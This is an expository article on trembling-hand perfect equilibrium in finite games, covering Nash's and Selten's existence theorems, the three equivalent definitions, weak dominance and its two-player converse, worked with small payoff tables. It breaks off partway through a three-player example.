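# Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and whether every finite game has one in pure strategies

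## Finite games, Nash equilibrium and weakly dominated choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, usually shortened to perfect equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium that remains reasonable when every player may, with a very small probability, choose any action by mistake. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if the players may randomise. But some finite games have no perfect equilibrium in which every player makes one definite choice, including some that do have Nash equilibria of that kind.

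### The parts of a finite game

A finite game in normal form has finitely many players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A pure strategy is a single definite choice. The players choose simultaneously and independently, and their choices form a profile, a list of one strategy for each player. Player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number to every profile, with higher numbers for outcomes that player i prefers. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

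In matching pennies, the standard small example, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a pure strategy counts as the special case that puts probability 1 on one of them. If sⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability with which player j chooses aⱼ, then player i's expected payoff from the mixed profile s is

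uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · ∏ⱼ sⱼ(aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pure profiles a. In words, take the payoff in each cell, weight it by the probability that play lands there, and add up. If the row player in matching pennies shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player expects (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and the column player expects the negative of that.

A best reply is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. With those strategies fixed, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is a best reply.

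A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others':

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. No player gains by changing strategy alone. In a strict equilibrium the inequality is strict for every alternative, so that any player who changes strategy alone loses by it. Strict equilibria are always pure. A player who mixes two pure strategies in equilibrium must be getting the same from both, and could therefore drop one of them at no cost.

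*Strategic equilibrium*, a survey by van Damme (2002), sets out an argument for focusing on Nash equilibria. Suppose a theory recommends a strategy to each player, everybody knows the theory, and nobody can enforce an agreement. If some player would do better by ignoring the advice when the others follow it, the theory is self-defeating. A theory that recommends one profile must therefore recommend a Nash equilibrium. The argument leaves open whether every Nash equilibrium deserves to be recommended, and Selten's work begins from the observation that some do not.

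### Matching pennies and Nash's theorem

Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells the losing player would have won by turning the coin over. If the players may randomise, there is exactly one equilibrium. The row player chooses heads with probability p and the column player with probability q. If q is above ½, the row player's only best reply is heads. The column player's only best reply to heads is tails, which contradicts q being above ½. The same reasoning rules out q below ½ and any p other than ½. At p = q = ½, both players have an expected payoff of 0 and neither can improve on it.

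Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The mathematician John Nash first proved this in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and gave a more elementary proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

The second proof defines a rule for adjusting any mixed profile. For each pure strategy of each player, the rule takes the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or zero if the switch would bring a loss, and adds this to the strategy's probability. It then rescales so that each player's probabilities sum to 1. The rule is continuous and turns every mixed profile into a mixed profile, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, implies that it leaves at least one profile unchanged.

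Such a profile must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one earns no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, the rescaling would reduce the probability of the zero-gain strategy and so change the profile. Since the profile does not change, no player can gain by switching strategies.

The proof of Nash's theorem needs the whole continuum of mixtures, because pure profiles are isolated points and a continuous rule can move every one of them, as happens in matching pennies. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, and games without one are not rare. Van Damme reports a 1970 calculation by Melvin Dresher that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has a pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

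There are two reasons to prefer a pure equilibrium where one exists. First, few people would be comfortable making an important decision by tossing a coin. Second, as van Damme explains, each pure strategy in a player's equilibrium mixture gives that player the same expected payoff as the mixture. The only reason to randomise in the right proportions is therefore to keep the other players in equilibrium, and it is not obvious why a player would want to do that. One reply is that a mixture describes what the others believe about a player who in fact follows a definite rule. That reading removes much of the awkwardness, but it also changes what an equilibrium describes.

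### Weak dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. As Nash noted, no equilibrium can involve a strictly dominated strategy, because the player would gain by switching to the strategy that dominates it.

A strategy is weakly dominated if another of the player's strategies never does worse and sometimes does better. In symbols, s″ᵢ weakly dominates s′ᵢ if uᵢ(s″ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ, with strict inequality for at least one s₋ᵢ. Only the other players' pure strategies need to be checked, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure strategies.

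The dominating strategy may itself be mixed, and sometimes only a mixed one will do. Suppose the row player has three strategies and gets these payoffs (the column player's do not matter here):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neither Top nor Middle weakly dominates Bottom, because Top has a lower payoff against Centre and Middle has a lower payoff against Left. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between Top and Middle has an expected payoff of 2 against Left, 2 against Centre and 1 against Right. That equals Bottom's payoff in the first two columns and exceeds it in the third, so Bottom is weakly dominated, although comparing pure strategies in pairs would not show this.

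Bottom is still a best reply to some beliefs. For example, all three rows give a payoff of 2 against an opponent who plays Left and Centre with equal probability. More generally, a weakly dominated strategy has the same expected payoff as the strategy that dominates it when the player is certain that the opponents will avoid the choices against which it does worse. Nash equilibrium assumes this certainty, so it can include weakly dominated strategies.

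The sixth example in Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* has an equilibrium in weakly dominated choices. It is a two-by-two game in which both players get 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three. The cell diagonally opposite the one where both get 1 is an equilibrium, since neither player can escape 0 by moving alone. Nash called it "an example of instability" but did not pursue the matter there. Players might avoid this equilibrium because they would both get more by coordinating on the better cell. The following game separates the problem of low payoffs from that of instability.

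| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Up/Left is a strict equilibrium because a player who deviates alone falls from 1 to 0. Down/Right is also an equilibrium. If the column player chooses Right, the row player gets 2 from either row, and if the row player chooses Down, the column player gets 2 from either column, so neither can gain by deviating. The game has no other equilibria, pure or mixed. If the column player puts any probability on Left, the row player's only best reply is Up, and the column player's only best reply to Up is Left.

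Both strategies in Down/Right are weakly dominated. Up gives the row player the same payoff as Down against Right (2) and a higher payoff against Left (1 rather than 0). By symmetry, Left weakly dominates Right for the column player. Each player is choosing a strategy that can only do as well as the alternative or worse, and the only reason to choose it is complete confidence that the other player will also play their part in Down/Right.

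Yet Down/Right pays both players 2, twice what they get at Up/Left, and two players who could sign a contract would sign for it. Without a contract, nothing binds them to that agreement. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player expects 2 − q from Up and 2 − 2q from Down. Up pays q more, so it is the better choice whenever there is any chance of Left, however small. This is why Down/Right fails Selten's test and Up/Left passes it.

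### From empty threats to trembles

Selten reached this test by a different route, through games in which players move one after another, which game theorists describe in extensive form, as a tree of moves. In *Reinhard Selten Biographical*, his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that in the early 1960s he was running experiments on competition among a few firms whose customers react slowly to prices. The full model was too hard to analyse, so he solved a simplified version and found a natural equilibrium. But the game had many other equilibria, and he needed a way to explain what distinguished his from them.

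Van Damme uses a much smaller game, similar to Selten's own example, that shows the problem with the others and can be told as a story about two firms. An entrant may stay out of a market, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 3. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either fights, which leaves both with 0, or gives way, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. "Stay out" together with "fight if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would get 0 by entering and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a fight that never takes place. But an incumbent who faced an entrant would give way, since 1 is better than 0, and the entrant can work this out. The threat is empty because carrying it out would not be in the incumbent's interest when the time came. Mäler described empty threats this way in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten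 shared with Nash and John Harsanyi.

Selten addressed this problem in 1965 with what is now called subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that forms a complete game of its own, and a subgame perfect equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and fighting is not optimal there, so the equilibrium with the empty threat is not subgame perfect.

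Written as a table, the entry game has the same defect as Down/Right. Fighting is weakly dominated, because it gives the incumbent the same payoff as giving way if the entrant stays out and a lower payoff if the entrant comes in. But the table leaves out the game tree, and therefore the subgame on which the 1965 definition depends.

That dependence is a weakness even for games that do have a tree. Van Damme gives an example in which player 1 either takes a safe outcome worth 2 to each player or goes on to a two-by-two game against player 2. If player 2 learns that player 1 has gone on, the two-by-two game is a subgame, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium player 1 goes on and gets 3. If only the order of events changes, so that player 1 makes both decisions at once and player 2 learns neither before choosing, the game has no proper subgame. A second equilibrium is then also subgame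 perfect. In it, player 1 takes the safe outcome because player 2 plans a reply that would be poor if player 1 went on and played as in the first equilibrium. The change affects which equilibria are subgame perfect even though it seems immaterial, since player 2's choice matters only when player 1 goes on.

Selten writes that he realised "very soon" that subgame perfection had not completely solved the problem. He presented his new answer in a 1974 working paper and published it in a journal the following year. In the abstract, he concedes that his earlier use of the word "perfect" was premature, and gives the 1965 concept its present name, "subgame perfect".

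Selten's new idea was to ensure that play can reach every part of the game. He supposed that at each decision a player may, with a small probability, suffer "momentary insanity" and make any of the available moves. Planning to fight then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff, because entry will sometimes happen by accident. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such error-prone games as the probability of error shrinks to zero. Since the definition refers to mistakes and not to subgames, it applies to games written as tables as well as trees, including cases like Down/Right.

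Selten's existence theorem, like Nash's, allows mixed strategies, so it does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Three questions follow. What does perfection require of a strategy profile, and is that more than the absence of weakly dominated strategies? Which finite games have a perfect equilibrium in pure strategies? How hard is it computationally to find a perfect equilibrium, or to check that a given profile is one?

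## What a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is

Perfect equilibrium has three standard formal definitions, all equivalent. Selten's definition uses altered games in which every player must play every action with positive probability. The other two don't use altered games, and the third is usually the easiest to apply to a particular profile.

### Games with trembles

A perturbed version of a finite normal-form game has the same players and payoffs, but each player i must play every pure strategy aᵢ with probability at least ηᵢ(aᵢ). These minimum probabilities are small and positive, and each player's add up to less than 1.

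These minimum probabilities stand for mistakes. As van Damme describes Selten's model, player i intends to play some strategy tᵢ but makes a mistake with probability εᵢ. An unspecified psychological mechanism then takes over and picks each action with some positive probability σᵢ(aᵢ). If each player moves only once, the total probability of aᵢ is

(1 − εᵢ) · tᵢ(aᵢ) + εᵢ · σᵢ(aᵢ),

which is never less than εᵢσᵢ(aᵢ). Setting ηᵢ(aᵢ) equal to that product gives the perturbed game. The chance of a mistake does not depend on what the player intended, and the players make their mistakes independently of one another. Otherwise the model leaves the mistakes open. A player may be a thousand times more likely to slip into one action than into another.

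A Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game is a permitted profile from which no player gains by moving alone to another permitted strategy. Since expected payoff is a weighted average over pure strategies, a player does best by giving inferior ones as little probability as the rules allow. A permitted profile s is therefore an equilibrium of the perturbed game exactly when

sᵢ(aᵢ) = ηᵢ(aᵢ) for every player i and every aᵢ that is not a best reply to s₋ᵢ.

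Selten calls a profile s a perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero, and an equilibrium of each game, such that these equilibria converge to s.

### The two-by-two game with a one per cent tremble

The game from the previous section shows how the definition works.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

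Set the minimum probability of every action at 0.01, and suppose that the column player intends Right. Left then happens 1 per cent of the time, and the row player expects

- from Up: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99
- from Down: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

Up is better, so the row player cannot intend Down in equilibrium. The payoffs are symmetric, so the column player likewise prefers Left. The perturbed game therefore has no equilibrium near Down/Right.

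Now suppose the column player intends Left and so plays it with probability 0.99. The row player expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 from Up and only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 from Down. Likewise, when the row player intends Up, the column player expects 1.01 from Left and 0.02 from Right. The profile in which the row player plays Up and the column player plays Left, each with probability 0.99, is therefore an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

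The result is the same for smaller or unequal trembles. Up is the better choice whenever Left has positive probability, which it always does in a perturbed game. So every perturbed version of this game has only one equilibrium, which puts as much probability as possible on Up and on Left. As the trembles shrink to zero, this equilibrium converges to Up/Left, which is therefore the game's only perfect equilibrium.

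### Two more definitions

The second definition comes from the economist Roger Myerson. It replaces the perturbed game with a direct condition on profiles. A profile is fully mixed if every player gives every pure strategy a positive probability. A fully mixed profile s is ε-perfect if

uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ) implies sᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ ε, for every player i and all pure strategies aᵢ and bᵢ.

In an ε-perfect profile, each player may make any mistake but plays each inferior action with probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. In the example, the profile that puts probability 0.99 on Up and 0.99 on Left is 0.01-perfect.

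Under the third definition, a profile s is perfect if some sequence of fully mixed profiles s¹, s², s³, … converges to s and, for every player i, the strategy sᵢ is a best reply to every member of the sequence. This definition uses neither minimum probabilities nor ε. According to Topolyan's *Existence of Perfect Equilibria* (2009), Selten called this a "substitute sequence". Its members need not be equilibria. They represent doubts about whether everyone will play s, which fade as the sequence converges.

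For a pure profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the third definition comes down to a list of inequalities. There must be fully mixed profiles sᵏ in which the probability of aᵢ tends to 1 for every player i, and which satisfy

uᵢ(aᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) for every player i, every alternative pure strategy bᵢ and every k.

The same sequence has to work for all players at once, a condition that first makes a difference with three players.

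Under this version, Down/Right has no substitute sequence, because Down is never a best reply when Left has positive probability. Up/Left does have one, in which each player makes the unintended choice with probability 1/(k + 2) in the k-th profile. The intended choice then has an expected payoff of 1 + 1/(k + 2), and the other has 2/(k + 2), which is always less.

The third definition also implies that every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so a weak inequality that holds at every member of a convergent sequence also holds at its limit. The converse is false, since Down/Right is a Nash equilibrium but not a perfect one. In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), Myerson defined a subset of the perfect equilibria, the proper equilibria, by requiring mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be much less likely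 than mistakes that lose less.

### Why the three definitions agree

Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, states the equivalence as a theorem and leaves the proof to textbooks. The proof is short enough to give here. It shows that the first definition implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first.

In an equilibrium of a perturbed game, each player plays every inferior action with exactly its minimum probability. If all the minimums are at most ε, the equilibrium is ε-perfect. A limit of equilibria of perturbed games whose minimums go to zero is therefore also a limit of ε-perfect profiles with ε going to zero.

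Suppose that the profiles sᵏ are εₖ-perfect, that εₖ goes to zero and that sᵏ converges to s. Then dropping finitely many early members of the sequence leaves a substitute sequence for s. Take any pure strategy aᵢ that s uses with positive probability, say 0.3. Far enough along the sequence, the probability of aᵢ in sᵏ is close to 0.3 and therefore above εₖ. A pure strategy that isn't a best reply to sᵏ has probability at most εₖ, so aᵢ must be a best reply. Because there are finitely many players and pure strategies, from some point on this holds for every pure strategy that s uses. From then on, each sᵢ mixes only best replies to sᵏ, so it is itself a best reply to sᵏ.

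Suppose that each sᵢ is a best reply to every sᵏ. Then we can construct a perturbed game for each k that has sᵏ as an equilibrium. The minimum probability of a pure strategy that s does not use is its probability in sᵏ. For a pure strategy that s does use, the minimum is 1/(k + 1) times that probability. Each player's minimums add up to less than 1, and all of them shrink to zero as k grows. Only pure strategies that s uses have probabilities above their minimums, and these are best replies to sᵏ because sᵢ is. Every pure strategy that is not a best reply therefore has its minimum probability, which is the condition for an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

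If s uses only some of the available actions, whether it is a best response to the profiles in the sequence can depend on the relative probabilities of the unused actions. We are free to choose these probabilities when we construct the sequence.

### Selten's existence theorem

Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* proves, in two parts, that every finite game in normal form has at least one perfect equilibrium.

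The first part shows that every perturbed game has an equilibrium. For each action aᵢ, player i has one extreme permitted strategy, which gives aᵢ as much probability as possible and every other action only its minimum. There are finitely many of these extreme strategies, and their mixtures are exactly player i's permitted strategies. The perturbed game is therefore equivalent to an ordinary finite game with the extreme strategies as its pure strategies, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Van Damme reaches the same conclusion from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign a set of points to each point. Here the rule assigns to each permitted profile the set of permitted best replies to it.

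The second part starts with a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities shrink to zero, and one equilibrium from each game. These equilibria may not converge. But each one is a profile, a list of finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and every infinite sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges. The limit is also a profile, because probabilities that add up to 1 at every stage add up to 1 in the limit. Since the minimum probabilities still shrink to zero along the subsequence, its limit is a perfect equilibrium by Selten's definition.

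Topolyan calls this proof indirect, since it finds a perfect equilibrium through equilibria of other games, and offers a direct one. The direct proof starts with the rule that assigns to each fully mixed profile its best replies. It extends the rule to every other profile by taking limits of the best replies to fully mixed profiles that approach it. In the two-by-two game, the only reply to Down/Right under the extended rule is Up/Left, because Up and Left are the only best replies to every fully mixed profile nearby. A profile is a perfect equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set of replies. For profiles that are not fully mixed, this set can have a shape that the usual fixed-point theorems do not allow, so Topolyan proves a new theorem. Its proof also approaches the limit through fully mixed profiles, an idea borrowed from Selten.

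### Why the limit need not be pure

The proof does not show that the equilibrium is pure. In the equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees for a perturbed game, the players may deliberately mix their extreme strategies, and a sequence of such equilibria can converge to a mixed profile.

This happens in matching pennies. As long as every minimum probability is below ½, the perturbed game has only one equilibrium, for the same reason as the original game. In that equilibrium, both players show heads with probability ½. It stays the same as the trembles shrink, so it is also the limit.

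A game has a pure perfect equilibrium if perturbed games with arbitrarily small trembles have equilibria in which every player uses a single extreme strategy, so that nobody intends to randomise. There are only finitely many pure profiles, so as the trembles shrink to zero, the players must intend at least one of them infinitely often. The equilibria in which they intend that profile converge to it, so it is a perfect equilibrium.

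The converse also holds. If a pure profile has a substitute sequence, the perturbed games built around that sequence have equilibria of this kind, because each player plays every action except the intended one with its minimum probability. So a finite game has a pure perfect equilibrium exactly when it has perturbed versions with arbitrarily small trembles that have an equilibrium without deliberate randomising.

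A pure Nash equilibrium in the original game does not guarantee a pure trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because trembles can eliminate it, as they eliminate Down/Right. Another pure equilibrium survives in that game, but the existence proof does not show that one survives in every game.

### Some trembles or all trembles

Each of the three definitions requires only that some sequence of trembles supports the equilibrium. A small game shows how much this allows. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) uses the game for a puzzle about deleting dominated strategies.

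| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player always does best with Top. The column player gets 0 from either column against Top, so only the row player's mistakes matter. The column player's expected payoff is the probability of Middle from playing Left and the probability of Bottom from playing Right. Left is therefore the only best reply if Middle is the more likely mistake, and Right is if Bottom is more likely, so Top/Left and Top/Right are both perfect. When the two mistakes are equally likely, any mixture of the columns is a best reply, so Top with any such mixture is perfect too.

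Harsanyi and Selten required equal trembles in a stricter concept that, van Damme reports, they named uniformly perfect equilibrium. If the column player's payoff at Bottom/Right is changed from 1 to 2, equal trembles support only Right, because its expected payoff is now twice the probability of Bottom. Top/Left is still perfect, because a sequence in which Middle is three times as likely as Bottom supports it. The difference affects computation. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) defines its perturbed games with the same minimum probability ε for every action. As ε goes to zero, the limits of these games' equilibria are always perfect equilibria, but they need not include every perfect equilibrium, as Top/Left shows.

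Kim regards the free choice of trembles as a weakness, because a supporter of an equilibrium can pick one sequence that favours it and ignore every sequence that does not. Akira Okada (1981) had already responded to this concern in *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*, judging the stability of perfect equilibria insufficient and defining a strictly perfect equilibrium. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014) compare the two definitions in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*. An equilibrium s is perfect if *some* sequence of perturbed games with vanishing trembles has equilibria that converge to s, and strictly perfect if *every* such sequence does.

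Up/Left passes this stronger test, and so does any strict equilibrium. A player who deviates from a strict equilibrium loses a definite amount, which small enough trembles of any kind cannot offset. The equilibrium of matching pennies also passes, because the same strategies remain an equilibrium when small trembles are added.

The three-row game, however, has no strictly perfect equilibrium. When Middle is always the more likely mistake, the equilibria of the perturbed games converge only to Top/Left. When Bottom is always more likely, they converge to Top/Right. No profile is the limit in both cases, so Selten's existence theorem does not extend to Okada's concept.

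One response is to look for a set of equilibria instead of a single profile. Discussing a similar game, van Damme finds any specific recommendation to the second player "somewhat artificial", since the best choice depends on exactly how the first player is irrational, which the theory does not model. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed stable sets. A stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In the three-row game, Top/Left and Top/Right together form one. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that an equilibrium is strictly perfect exactly when it forms a stable set on its own.

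The definitions also stop being equivalent when "some" is replaced by "all". Kohlberg proposed the "all" version of the third definition, in which each player's strategy must be a best reply to every fully mixed sequence that converges to the equilibrium. He called such an equilibrium truly perfect. Kim proves that every truly perfect equilibrium is strictly perfect, but that the converse is false. For example, the equilibrium of matching pennies is strictly perfect but not truly perfect, because tossing a fair coin is no longer a best reply when the opponent shows heads with a probability even slightly above ½.

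### The objection about negligible mistakes

Both players get a payoff of 2 at Down/Right and 1 at Up/Left. Down/Right fails Selten's test and Up/Left passes, because of mistakes whose probability goes to zero. When the probability of a mistake is 1 per cent, Up is better than Down by only 0.01. It seems perverse to give up half of everyone's payoff for such a small advantage, which disappears in the limit.

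But neither player can make that trade. They choose independently, so the row player cannot change the column player's choice from Right to Left by choosing Up. Up weakly dominates Down, so it gives the row player at least as high a payoff whatever the column player does. The payoff falls from 2 to 1 only because both players reason this way, and without an enforceable agreement neither can stop the other from doing so.

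The size of the tremble matters less than the objection implies, because each player is exactly indifferent at Down/Right, and any doubt about the other player breaks the tie in the same direction. Hillas and Kohlberg state more generally that strategies the players expect to have zero probability "nevertheless remain relevant, at least when it comes to breaking ties". Kohlberg and Mertens went further, according to van Damme, and took it as a basic postulate of decision theory that a rational player never chooses a weakly dominated strategy, whether or not players make mistakes.

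Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish two interpretations of the trembles. In the first, players really do make mistakes, and perfect rationality makes sense only as a limiting case. In the second, the trembles represent slight uncertainty about what other players will do. A row player who is almost sure the column player will choose Right, but cannot rule out that the column player has reasoned about the game differently, has the same reason to choose Up as one who fears a mistake.

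Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, removed even the small positive probability by giving each player a ranked list of beliefs instead of a single probability distribution. The player compares strategies under the first belief and uses the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose the row player's first belief is that the column player chooses Right for certain, and the second is that the column player chooses Left. This ranking makes Left infinitely less likely than Right. Under the first belief, Up and Down both give a payoff of 2. Under the second, Up gives 1 and Down gives 0, so the row player chooses Up.

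Blume and colleagues proved that in two-player games the perfect equilibria are exactly the profiles that such players can sustain when their lists of beliefs include every one of the opponent's actions. With more players, the result needs further assumptions about whether beliefs are shared and independent. Given this theorem, a critic of the test has to maintain that a player may disregard some of the opponent's actions altogether, even when nothing else separates two strategies. Calling the mistakes too rare to matter is not enough, because they already have zero probability in the ordinary sense.

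Perfection tests only whether an equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning that no player who expects it has a reason to depart from it. It does not predict which equilibrium people will choose. In another example from Hillas and Kohlberg, two players get 10 each if they coordinate on one cell, 1 each if they coordinate on the opposite cell, and 0 otherwise. Both cells are strict equilibria, so both are perfect. Hillas and Kohlberg grant that the worse one is unintuitive but still regard it as self-enforcing. Perfection can rule out an equilibrium with high payoffs and keep one with low payoffs, or keep both, as it does here.

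A more serious limitation is that the case against Down/Right depends on an exact tie. If both players' payoffs in that cell rise from 2 to 2.01, and the column player chooses Left with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is 2.01 × (1 − q) from Down and 2 − q from Up. Down is better whenever q is below about 0.0099. Only trembles approaching zero matter, so Down/Right is now a perfect equilibrium, and a strict one. An analyst who does not know the payoffs to within a hundredth of a unit therefore cannot tell whether Selten's test excludes it.

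## Weak dominance and perfection with two players and with three

Both players use weakly dominated strategies at Down/Right, and the profile fails Selten's test for perfection. In a finite game, so does every profile that contains a weakly dominated strategy. The converse also holds for Nash equilibria in two-player games, where any equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect, but with three players such an equilibrium can be imperfect.

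### Why trembles rule out weakly dominated strategies

Suppose that s is a perfect equilibrium and that some strategy tᵢ weakly dominates player i's strategy sᵢ. By the third definition, sᵢ is a best reply to every member of a substitute sequence s¹, s², s³, …. Every member is fully mixed, so each combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions has a positive probability sᵏ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ). The gain from switching to tᵢ is

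uᵢ(tᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) = Σ sᵏ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ. Because tᵢ weakly dominates sᵢ, no bracket is negative and at least one is positive. The gain is therefore positive, and sᵢ is not a best reply after all. This contradiction proves the claim.

The same argument applies to each pure strategy that sᵢ uses, since each is also a best reply to sᵏ. Checking only the pure strategies would not be enough, because a mixed strategy can be dominated even when none of the pure strategies it uses is. Suppose a player has three strategies whose payoffs against the opponent's two actions are 4 and 0, 0 and 4, and 3 and 3. No strategy dominates either of the first two, but playing each of them with probability 1/2 gives expected payoffs of 2 and 2, which are worse than the third strategy's 3 and 3.

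The proof does not require the players to make their mistakes independently. It requires only that every combination of actions has positive probability.

The existence of a Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies depends on the game being finite. Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *Perfect and limit admissible perfect equilibria in discontinuous games*, notes that some games with infinitely many strategies have a single Nash equilibrium, in weakly dominated strategies. In an example from van Damme, two players each choose a number from 0 to ½, and each player's best reply to a positive number is half of it. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But choosing 0 always gives a payoff of zero, while choosing a positive number gives zero against 0 and a positive payoff against any other choice. Any theory that selects a Nash equilibrium in this game must therefore select a weakly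 dominated strategy.

### The converse for two players

Van Damme proved the two-player converse in 1983. The main step is to show that a strategy that is not weakly dominated is a best reply to some fully mixed strategy of the opponent. In the earlier three-row example, where Top yields 4, 0 and 1, Middle 0, 4 and 1, and Bottom 2, 2 and 0, Bottom is a best reply only if the third column has probability zero. If we raise Bottom's third payoff from 0 to 2, Bottom is no longer weakly dominated, and it is a best reply to an opponent who plays each column with probability ⅓, since it yields 2 and the other rows each yield 5/3.

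For the general proof, let s₁ be a strategy of the row player that is not weakly dominated, and let the column player have m actions. For each strategy t of the row player, let d(t) be the list of the row player's payoff from t minus the payoff from s₁ in each of the m columns. The list d(s₁) is all zeros. Any list d(t) with a positive entry also has a negative one, because otherwise t would weakly dominate s₁.

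Now let C be the set of all these lists and their non-negative multiples, and let P be the set of lists of m non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of its members. They have no member in common, since a member of P has a positive entry and no negative ones. C is also closed, because the row player has finitely many pure strategies, and P is closed and bounded. The separating hyperplane theorem, which puts a flat boundary between two such sets, therefore gives weights q = (q₁, …, qₘ) and a number c such that

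q · x < c < q · p for every x in C and every p in P,

where q · x = q₁x₁ + … + qₘxₘ. Three facts follow.

- C contains the list of zeros, so c is positive.
- If q · x were positive for some x in C, a large enough multiple of x would push it above c. So q · x ≤ 0 for every x in C.
- P contains the list with 1 in position b and 0 everywhere else, so q_b > c > 0 for every column b.

The weights are all positive, so dividing them by their sum gives a fully mixed strategy for the column player. Against that strategy, the row player's expected gain from switching from s₁ to t is proportional to q · d(t), which is never positive, so s₁ is a best reply.

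This strategy supplies the trembles. Let (s₁, s₂) be a Nash equilibrium in which neither strategy is weakly dominated. Choose a fully mixed strategy q₂ of player 2 to which s₁ is a best reply, and a fully mixed strategy q₁ of player 1 to which s₂ is a best reply. For k = 2, 3, 4, …, set

s₁ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) · s₁ + (1/k) · q₁ and s₂ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) · s₂ + (1/k) · q₂.

These profiles are fully mixed and converge to (s₁, s₂). Player 1's payoff from any strategy against s₂ᵏ is the weighted average of that strategy's payoffs against s₂ and q₂. Since s₁ is a best reply to both, it is also a best reply to s₂ᵏ. The same holds for player 2, so the profiles form a substitute sequence and (s₁, s₂) is perfect.

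With two players, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A two-player game therefore has a pure perfect equilibrium exactly when it has a pure Nash equilibrium of this kind. Checking this does not require constructing a sequence of trembles. A linear program can test for dominance, as Miltersen (2018) notes in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*.

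### The gap with three players

Hillas and Kohlberg note that the two sets of equilibria may differ when there are more than two players. A small game shows how. Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses Front or Back. Left pays player 2 one unit more than Right whatever the others do, and Front pays player 3 one unit more than Back. Left and Front are therefore strictly dominant, and Right and Back occur only by mistake. Player 1 chooses between two rows with these payoffs:

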